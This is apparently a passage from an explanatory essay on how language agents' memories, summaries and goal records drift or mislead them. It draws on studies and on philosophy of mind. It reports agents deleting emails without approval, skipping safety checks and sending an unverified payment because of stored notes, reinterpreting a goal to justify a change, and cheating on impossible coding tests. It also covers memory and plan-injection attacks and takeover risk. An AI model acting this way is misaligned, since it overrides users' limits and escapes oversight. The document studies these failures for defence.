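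Models are also poor at tracing a mistake back to their notes. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that when researchers distorted a stored record, the model cited that record in 97% of its wrong answers. Asked to diagnose these failures without being told the answer was wrong, the model found no fault two thirds of the time. Even when told, it mostly blamed its reasoning, because the record appeared to support the answer.

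An agent can also follow an error in its memory even after working out the right answer. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. The agent recognized that the answer to an arithmetic problem was 61, but doubled it to 122.

### Four faults and how to tell them apart

A false belief is only one of the ways in which a record can mislead an agent, and the remedies differ:

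| Fault | Example in the invoice library | Test |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The notes contain "the new framework cannot create temporary folders" | Try it, then remove the note and run the agent again |
| Plan overtaken by events | The plan includes a test file that the user has since withdrawn | Compare the plan's premises with later events |
| Dropped constraint | A summary reads "17 files left, get the tests passing" | Compare it with the user's words, then restore the limit and run the agent again |
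| New reading of the same words | The agent decides that an optional argument doesn't change the interface | Have the model judge the same list of example changes at the start and now |

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested how a stored false belief affected an agent's behaviour. They left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, without a task, and let them save what they learnt in text files. One agent wrongly recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief and left the model unchanged, the agent built significantly taller towers.

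The deletion proves that the note did harm, but not that it was false. Another agent had correctly noted that a block flies higher if thrown during a jump. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point, but it did better on a task that required putting many objects there, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand. A developer therefore also has to check whether a note is true. Agents sometimes check their own notes. One had recorded that a rock could not be placed, but it tried again higher up and succeeded.

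### Notes overtaken by events

A stale plan was right when the model wrote it, so checking how it was written will reveal nothing wrong. The event that made it obsolete may not even mention it. In an example from Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a user who cycles to work later mentions having broken a leg. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios of this type and asked three questions about each:

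- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A request that assumes the old fact, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan.
- A neutral request, such as one for a commuting plan for the week.

The best model answered 55.2% correctly. Models often found the new information but didn't act on it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a repair method that raised the score on these scenarios from 0.686 to 0.736 but had no effect on a harder set.

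A wrong date on a note can be worse than no date, which limits dating as a remedy. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry for a meeting in room B and an old note that placed it in room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, ignored the plain note but followed it every time when the researchers made it look as recent and plausible as they could. A date one day later than the calendar's was enough to mislead the larger models, unless the prompt also labelled the text as a note. A scaffold that dates a whole file by its last edit could cause the same error, since rewriting one line would make every old premise look current.

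All four models did almost perfectly when the researchers resolved the conflict before the model saw it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar result for memory stores. After facts had reversed, agents that only added entries to their stores did worse than agents with no memory, while withdrawing the contradicted entries kept accuracy steady. In the invoice library, the scaffold should remove a withdrawn test file from the plan and queue instead of appending a note about it.

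### Constraints missing from the summary

A summary can mislead an agent by leaving out an instruction, even if everything in it is true. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until the user approved. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

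The researchers then kept the same summary and inbox but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. Unapproved deletions fell to 13 sessions. The missing sentence therefore explains much of the problem but not all of it, since the agents in those 13 sessions had the instruction in the latest message.

Most of the summarizers in their wider tests were small or older models, and they kept only 17% of such constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the material. The losses compound because each summary draws on the one before. In the program-rebuilding runs of Salle and colleagues, the summaries had lost an average of 2.65 of the three rules by the 30th summary.

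### The same words, read differently

Now suppose nobody has altered or shortened anything. The goal record contains the sentence "do not change the public interface", but not the comparison of public functions that would define it. At the first file, the agent takes the sentence to mean that every public function must keep its name and arguments. At the 23rd file, the agent reads the colleague's comment and notices that the folder argument on `export_invoice` would be optional. Customers' existing calls would still work, so the agent concludes that the interface would be unchanged and adds the argument.

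The agent could repeat its goal word for word, and a comparison of the record with the original would show no difference. It would also report, quite sincerely, that it had respected the limit. Its new reading isn't absurd, since programmers themselves use the word "interface" in several ways:

| Change | "Names and arguments stay the same" | "Existing calls still work" | "Names, arguments and results stay the same" |
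|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `export_invoice` | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Add an optional folder argument | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Round tax differently | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Rewrite internal code with the same results | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Locking the goal record keeps its text the same, but the model's reading of that text can still change with context. By the 23rd file, the context includes a colleague's argument for a different reading, so the model may no longer treat the same changes as forbidden.

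The text is still useful, because all three readings forbid renaming the function, and most things an agent might do are equally clear. Problems arise with borderline changes, which are also the ones an agent can most easily justify to itself. If the programmer explained that only existing calls mattered, the agent should change its reading. But at the 23rd file it has learnt nothing about what the programmer meant, and the new reading happens to permit the change the comment asked for. That looks like a preference shift that has changed how the agent interprets the goal, rather than one that has made it act against the goal.

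There is little direct evidence of this fault. The nearest case is in *SysAdmin* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Pro could see a queue of upcoming tasks. After finishing its assigned task, it treated the queue as permission to start the next one, sometimes guessing the objective from the task's name. The researchers regarded this as a failure of capability, not an attempt to gain power. As far as the report shows, Gemini's interpretation of the queue didn't change during the run, but it acted on a list that the user meant as information as if it were an instruction.

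### Examples, tests and independent readers

One reply is to add one-line examples to the record, such as "an optional argument counts as a change". That example settles the colleague's request, but not whether the agent may change a default value or raise a different type of error. The model still has to interpret the examples in new cases, though each one leaves less room for a convenient reading.

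An executable test goes further, because a program applies the same criterion whatever the conversation contains. In Python, a simple version would be:

```python
from inspect import getmembers, isfunction, signature

def interface(library):
    return {name: str(signature(f))
            for name, f in getmembers(library, isfunction)
            if not name.startswith("_")}

assert interface(original) == interface(migrated)
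```

The check fails if the agent adds the argument, because the entry for `export_invoice` changes from `(invoice)` to `(invoice, folder=None)`. It still passes if the agent changes how the function rounds tax. The script checks only one interpretation of the goal, and whoever wrote it may have chosen the wrong one. The agent also must not be able to edit the script or the copy of the original library.

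A third option is an independent reader, a separate model that receives the sentence and the code change but, like StateAct's finish gate, not the transcript. It may still misread the sentence, and its reading may change when the developer replaces it with a newer model. Only the programmer has the authority to settle borderline cases, so the scaffold could send a change to the programmer when the agent and the reader disagree about it, and save the answer as another example. This takes some of the programmer's time, and it fails if both models misread the sentence in the same way.

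### Tampering with memories and plans

Outsiders can also corrupt a record on purpose. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, studied an attacker who could alter a web agent's stored context or plan but not the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. The agents used GPT-4o. One, Agent-E, had a planner that compared the plan with the user's request. In tests of whether it would leak private data, Agent-E rejected every added step unrelated to the task, but up to 53% of attempts succeeded when the added steps seemed to follow from the task.

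Defences against malicious web pages, such as marking their content as data, worked well against attacks through those pages. They were much less effective against corrupted plans, which still led to leaks in 46% of attempts on Agent-E and 63% on an agent without a separate planner. Related additions changed the answer in 94.7% of attempts when the user had asked for an opinion, but in only 18.7% when the question was factual. Vague goals are easier to reinterpret because fewer of the agent's possible actions clearly conflict with them, and this probably makes them easier to corrupt too.

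An attacker doesn't always need access to the stored files. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) shows that ordinary users could corrupt a shared memory that later served other people. It recommends separate memories for different users and strong authentication. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents without active defences saved malicious entries in 98% of cases on average and acted on them in 60%. *Governance Decay* (2026) shows that an attacker can also influence a summary so that it omits a legitimate constraint, which leaves nothing suspicious in the record.

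Records can acquire false authority even without an attacker. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model condenses a conversation into lasting notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory design, some notes dropped the source of a claim and so gave the claim more authority than it deserved. The one exception had saved none of the claims in question. In the invoice library, "a colleague asked for a folder argument" could become "requirement: add a folder argument", and nothing in the note would show a later session that the requirement began as a colleague's request.

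### What each protection costs

| Protection | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | A suggestion that the agent treats as the user's instruction | A false note with a correct label | Labelling each note, and rules for what each source may authorize |
| Version history | Deleted or altered wording | A first version that was already wrong, or a new reading | Storage, and time to compare versions and repair copies |
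| Read-only goal | Changes to the goal by the agent | Errors in other records, or a new reading | The user has to make every legitimate change |
| Periodic check against the original request | Missing constraints and obvious departures | Plausible additions, or an error in the request | A model call or program run each time |

Labels have the best supporting evidence, at least for questions of authority. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the source of each note and saved that source with the note. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. Chen and colleagues found that labels made no difference unless they tracked whether a record was true. The two results are compatible. A label such as "from a colleague" shows that the folder argument isn't the user's requirement, but "written by the agent" doesn't distinguish the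 agent's true notes about temporary folders from its false ones.

A version history makes repair possible but not automatic. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that correcting a record may not change the rules that other agents derived from it. Agents may also make poor use of old versions. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores on any of their benchmarks, and on one, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

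A read-only goal takes little space to store, but it can become outdated if the user is slow to change it. It also protects only the instructions someone put in it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the scaffold added to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the constraints, and the models then complied with 93% to 96% of them. Processing 100,000 tokens of history took between 0.03 and 13 seconds, depending mostly on how many messages the user had written. But a list that can only grow will also keep limits the user has since lifted.

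A periodic check adds few calls; the Pokémon critic ran once every 25 turns. The larger risk is that each review gives the agent another chance to abandon a good plan, as in the earlier calculation of checking intervals. The result also depends on what the check compares. When Chen and colleagues accepted new records only if they agreed with existing ones, the share of false records rose to about 99% for every model, because the check favoured whatever most records already contained. Checks against the truth helped more early in a run than late, and their timing mattered more than their number. For the migration, this is a reason to test the claim about temporary folders after the first few files, before the agent builds the rest of its plan on it.

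## Whether the stored goal is the system's goal

Suppose the agent finishes the invoice migration successfully, with all 40 files done. At file 23 the model favoured the colleague's patch, but a program rejected the work until the public functions matched the original, so the agent removed the new argument. The model had favoured changing the interface for a while, and the stored goal is a sentence in a file, which has no wants. This complicates the natural description of the agent as wanting to keep the interface unchanged.

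The goal could belong to the model, to the record, or to the whole system of model, records and scaffold. Which of these is true affects where a developer should look to predict an agent's behaviour and what they must change to correct it.

### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that external records can be part of a mind is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which describes two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks to the same street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

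They don't extend this to every written record. Otto's notebook has four features that make the case convincing, and an agent's records share only some of them:

| Otto's notebook | The user's goal record | The model's scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | True if the scaffold keeps copying it into the context | Depends on whether the model opens it |
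| He can get at the information easily | Usually true | Usually true |
| He automatically accepts what he reads | Often false, since agents sometimes act against a goal in full view | Often true, even when the note is wrong |
| He consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down | The user wrote it, not the model | The model wrote it, perhaps in an earlier session |

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three features crucial and are unsure about the fourth.

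The first feature depends on the scaffold. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats part of an agent's identity, such as a concern for privacy, as active only when it is in the model's current context. A privacy rule that the scaffold doesn't retrieve from storage has no effect on the next action. Being inactive at times doesn't disqualify a stored record, because Inga's belief is also inactive while she sleeps. But the record has to come up when the agent needs it.

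The third feature is a bigger problem. Otto accepts what is in his notebook without question, but the migration agent can read the limit on the interface and add the argument anyway. An address also only helps Otto reach a place he already wants to visit, whereas a goal record has to determine what the agent pursues. Clark and Chalmers mention extended desires only in passing, with the example of a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. Even their claim about beliefs is disputed. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls it more contentious than their other claim, that a calculator someone always carries may be part of their cognitive processing.

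### Changing one part at a time

Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. Only the notebooks differ, so the difference in behaviour must come from them. A developer can test an agent the same way by changing its records and keeping the model, then changing the model and keeping the records.

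In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran the first kind of test. An agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the same model did a simulated high-stakes task in which a check would have revealed a problem. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

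Some notes contained goals that nobody had set. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", a judge model classified 77% to 99% of the resulting notes as standing goals. Only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to the current task.

Changing the record sometimes has a smaller effect. When Menon and colleagues edited the goal in the system prompt, Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old one. Their takeover experiment was a version of the reverse test. Every model had the same prompt and transcript, but only some returned to the stated goal.

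Liang and colleagues also compared models on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The agents had first written notes while repairing outdated tests. These notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Each model had written its own notes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its notes.

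If having a goal means being disposed to pursue it, these results favour attributing the goal to the whole system, because neither the record nor the model alone is enough to predict what the agent will do.

For the invoice library, a developer could run each of two models with two goal records, one that forbids optional arguments and one that allows them. If both models add the folder argument only when the record allows it, the record is a good guide to what the system will do. If one model adds it under both records, the developer should look at that model's own tendencies.

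*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method to study how models regard themselves. In each prompt, the model has to approve or decline a proposed change to a system. One change moves the system's memories to another system while its parameters, objective and preferences stay the same. Another replaces the objective and keeps the rest. The model's answers could show which parts it treats as important to itself, but they wouldn't establish which parts control its behaviour.

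### What makes a sentence a desire?

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, according to most leading theories, agents with stored goals have beliefs and desires. One of their examples is the character in the simulated village whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. They think the best candidate for that desire is a sentence in the character's memory. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) adds that a stored sentence counts as a desire because of the role the architecture assigns to it, so the same words in a file that the scaffold never reads would not be a desire.

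The theories differ on what a desire is. Dispositionalists define it as a disposition to do what the agent believes would bring something about. Interpretationists attribute a desire when it makes good sense of the agent's behaviour. Representationalists look for an internal representation with the right content and causal powers. All three can accept that the party planner wanted a party.

An agent that drifts is a harder case. At file 23, the sentence about the interface is still in the goal record and has some influence, so a representationalist could say the agent wants to respect the limit. But the agent is disposed to add the argument, so a dispositionalist would probably say it no longer wants to respect the limit, or wants to only weakly.

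The philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts that the village characters are agents and represent goals, but doubts that these goals are desires. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, explains the objection with Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he can but sees no value in doing so. His mental state reliably causes the action, but something seems to be missing. Butlin suggests that real desires develop through processes that tend to make them fit together, for instance when frustration leads someone to revise them. The designers fixed the village characters' goals in advance, and the characters reflect only on their memories. By this standard, a read-only goal record is unlikely to be a desire, even if the agent follows it reliably.

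According to the slides, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This rules out puppets but not language agents, because no designer has beliefs about each of a language agent's outputs.

However, the model inside the agent might control it as a puppeteer controls a puppet. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports that they find it plausible that models have beliefs and desires. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note in *AI Survival Stories* that at least one of them takes talk of AI systems' goals quite literally. If a model has beliefs and desires about everything the agent does, the agent could fail the test as a puppet does. An enforced plan makes that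 failure less likely, because an ordinary program then explains some of the agent's behaviour.

### The case for readable goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument about safety doesn't require a settled view of desire. It needs only agents that behave as though they have beliefs and desires. They set it out in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), with these main premises:

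1. The harder it is to align highly capable AI systems, the more likely people are to lose control of one, with catastrophic results.
2. Systems trained only to maximize a reward are hard to align, because designers may reward the wrong thing, the system may learn a different goal from the intended one, and people can't easily understand its decisions.
3. Users can give a language agent its goal in ordinary words, which its model understands.
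4. The agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as text, so people or weaker AI systems can detect a dangerous plan and stop it.
5. Language agents can become as capable as other kinds of AI, and developers are likely to deploy them widely.

In one of their examples, researchers trained a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learnt to flip the brick over. In another experiment, a system learnt to open chests where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it treated collecting them as a goal in itself. By contrast, a user can tell a language agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, or explain that keys are useful only for opening chests.

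Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe, assuming that AI with broad human-level abilities exists. They then give two examples of how language agents might reduce it:

| Claim, assuming the ones above it are true | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
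| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

They describe the overall effect as a roughly tenfold reduction, although the risk falls by factors of about 200 and five in the two examples. They also stress that precise probabilities are hard to assign.

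The three reduced probabilities all depend on the stored goal guiding what the agent does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, and that the risk in that case returns to 10%. Even with the large reduction, the total risk is then 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. This is 20 times the figure in the table, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the stored goal doesn't guide the agent.

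### Aims and reasons missing from the record

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that a future model might write a party plan that secretly served its own goals. They reply that the model doesn't know its outputs control an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead anyone. They add that because the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, it could pursue a long-term plan only by saving information in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

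The first reply is out of date. Codex's prompt describes the available tools and current permissions, so the model has plenty of evidence that it is controlling an agent. The second reply is stronger, but a model can depart from the record without a secret plan. If it tends to favour privacy over its instructions, as GPT-5 mini did in the experiments by Saebo and colleagues, that tendency can recur in every session without being written down.

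People can also read a record and misjudge its effects. Liang and colleagues had a judge model rate how far each note went beyond the user's instruction, and the ratings did not consistently predict how often agents skipped safety checks. A reader of the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted on the Alignment Forum asked how much of someone's real beliefs and desires text can capture, since a person planning something can draw on everything encoded in their brain as well as what they have written down.

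The reasons a model writes down may also not be the ones that determine its actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the prompts in language agents wouldn't contain such hints, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same mistake when they tried similar prompts. But an agent's context includes whatever it reads while it works, and this can contain hints that the user didn't put there, such as the colleague's comment in the build log.

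Asking an agent for its goal may reveal more than reading the stored one. Arike and colleagues asked agents for their goals after the goal-switching runs in the stock-market simulation, and the answers generally matched the agents' behaviour. The longer agents had pursued profit, the more they drifted and the more often their stated goals differed from the system prompt. The prompt still contained the original goal, so the agents' answers were a better guide to their behaviour.

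Those agents had no obvious reason to hide anything. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may benefit from appearing helpful. Tests that swap records or models are limited for the same reason, since an agent might follow every record a developer tries and still act differently when it expects no one to check.

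Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having a less advanced model assess each plan before the agent can act, or requiring several copies of the model to agree. Both would catch some bad plans, though copies of the same model may share its mistakes.

### A system more goal-directed than its model

Herd offers another reason to look beyond the model. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* compares a language model to a person who is excellent at automatic language processing but has no memory of events and can't plan or pursue goals. Scaffolds such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI add these abilities. Herd calls the resulting system a language model cognitive architecture, with the model at its centre.

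AutoGPT was a weak example of what Herd describes, because it hardly improved on GPT-4 alone. Newer models need less help from a scaffold, but a goal loop like Codex's still fits the description well because it keeps the system working after the model would have stopped.

In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares uses "wanting" for this kind of persistence, in which a system keeps returning to a target whatever obstacles it meets. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about what happens inside such a system. A commenter on the post argues that a system can achieve long-term goals even if none of its core components wants to, and gives corporations and language-model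 agents as examples.

Such a system can also include the people involved. A forum post on safety-first agent architectures defines a cognitive architecture as a set of linked parts that act intelligently as a whole, and it counts humans among the possible parts. By that definition, a programmer who decides borderline cases during the migration is part of the system whose goal is in question.

### Consistency on one task and coherence overall

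Some predictions about advanced AI are much stronger than the claim that it will finish its tasks. According to these predictions, a capable agent will act as though it gives every possible outcome *x* a score, *U*(*x*), and chooses the action *a* with the highest expected score:

Σ *P*(*x* | *a*) · *U*(*x*)

This matters for safety because power is useful for almost any goal, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note. An agent that could always raise its expected score by acquiring more power would have a reason to keep acquiring it.

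An agent that consistently pursues a recorded task needs much less coherence than this:

| | Consistent on a recorded task | Maximizing one utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes it ranks | Those the record distinguishes | All possible outcomes |
| Trade-offs with other tasks | The record may leave them open | Fixed by the utility function |
| When success is very likely | It can stop once a check passes | It acts on any option that raises the expected score |
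| When someone edits the goal | It can pursue the new one | It has a reason to resist if the change would lower its score |

The goal record for the migration defines success as moving all 40 files and leaving the interface unchanged. It doesn't specify whether 31 converted files are better than 40 with a changed interface, or how many tokens the agent should spend on the migration instead of another user's job. An agent could finish every migration and still make trade-offs that vary with context, as Trhlik and colleagues found in the models they tested. It could also avoid money pumps without ranking every outcome on one scale.

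A developer could bring an agent closer to the stronger kind of coherence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the sentences in an agent's memory don't come with probabilities or utilities. The village characters' model gives memories numerical importance scores, and they suggest adapting that process to assign probabilities and utilities.

Success on long tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent maximizes a single utility function. But if the model's preferences are inconsistent, that is only weak evidence that the system will be harmless. A scaffold can keep the system working towards one target even when the model's choices vary, and for many risks, persistent pursuit of one harmful target would be enough to cause the harm.

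### When persistence helps

Persistence makes a good goal more likely to succeed and a bad one more harmful. Let *a* be the probability that the recorded goal is good, *B* the benefit of achieving it, *H* the harm from achieving a bad one, and *c* the chance that people correct a bad goal in time. If persistence makes the agent equally better at achieving either kind, it is worth having when

*aB* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)*H*

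With *a* = 0.99 and no chance of correction, *H* must be less than 99 times *B*. If people correct nine out of ten bad goals in time, the limit rises to 990 times *B*.

The formula treats *c* as fixed, but a persistent agent may leave people fewer chances to intervene. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a user told the agent during a clean-up that there was no need to check. The agent later sent a simulated payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. Because of its note, the agent did not first ask the user, who could then have stopped the payment.

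Some bad goals come from users who mean harm. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that agents which are easy to align are also easy to misuse, so language agents could increase the overall danger. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that many of Yum's examples, such as better surveillance, would probably arrive without language agents. Yum's list also leaves out catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, the main risk language agents are supposed to reduce. The reply exposes a gap in Yum's argument, but doesn't establish whether the increase in misuse would outweigh the reduction in misalignment risk.

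Even a goal that was good when the user wrote it can become harmful if nobody can change it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that controls a submersible, mines the seabed and has no contact with its human overseers. It discovers an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They admit there is a real danger that the agent would keep mining, though they think a person might do the same. They suggest building automatic oversight into the agent, but that oversight would have to detect a kind of harm its designers had never considered.
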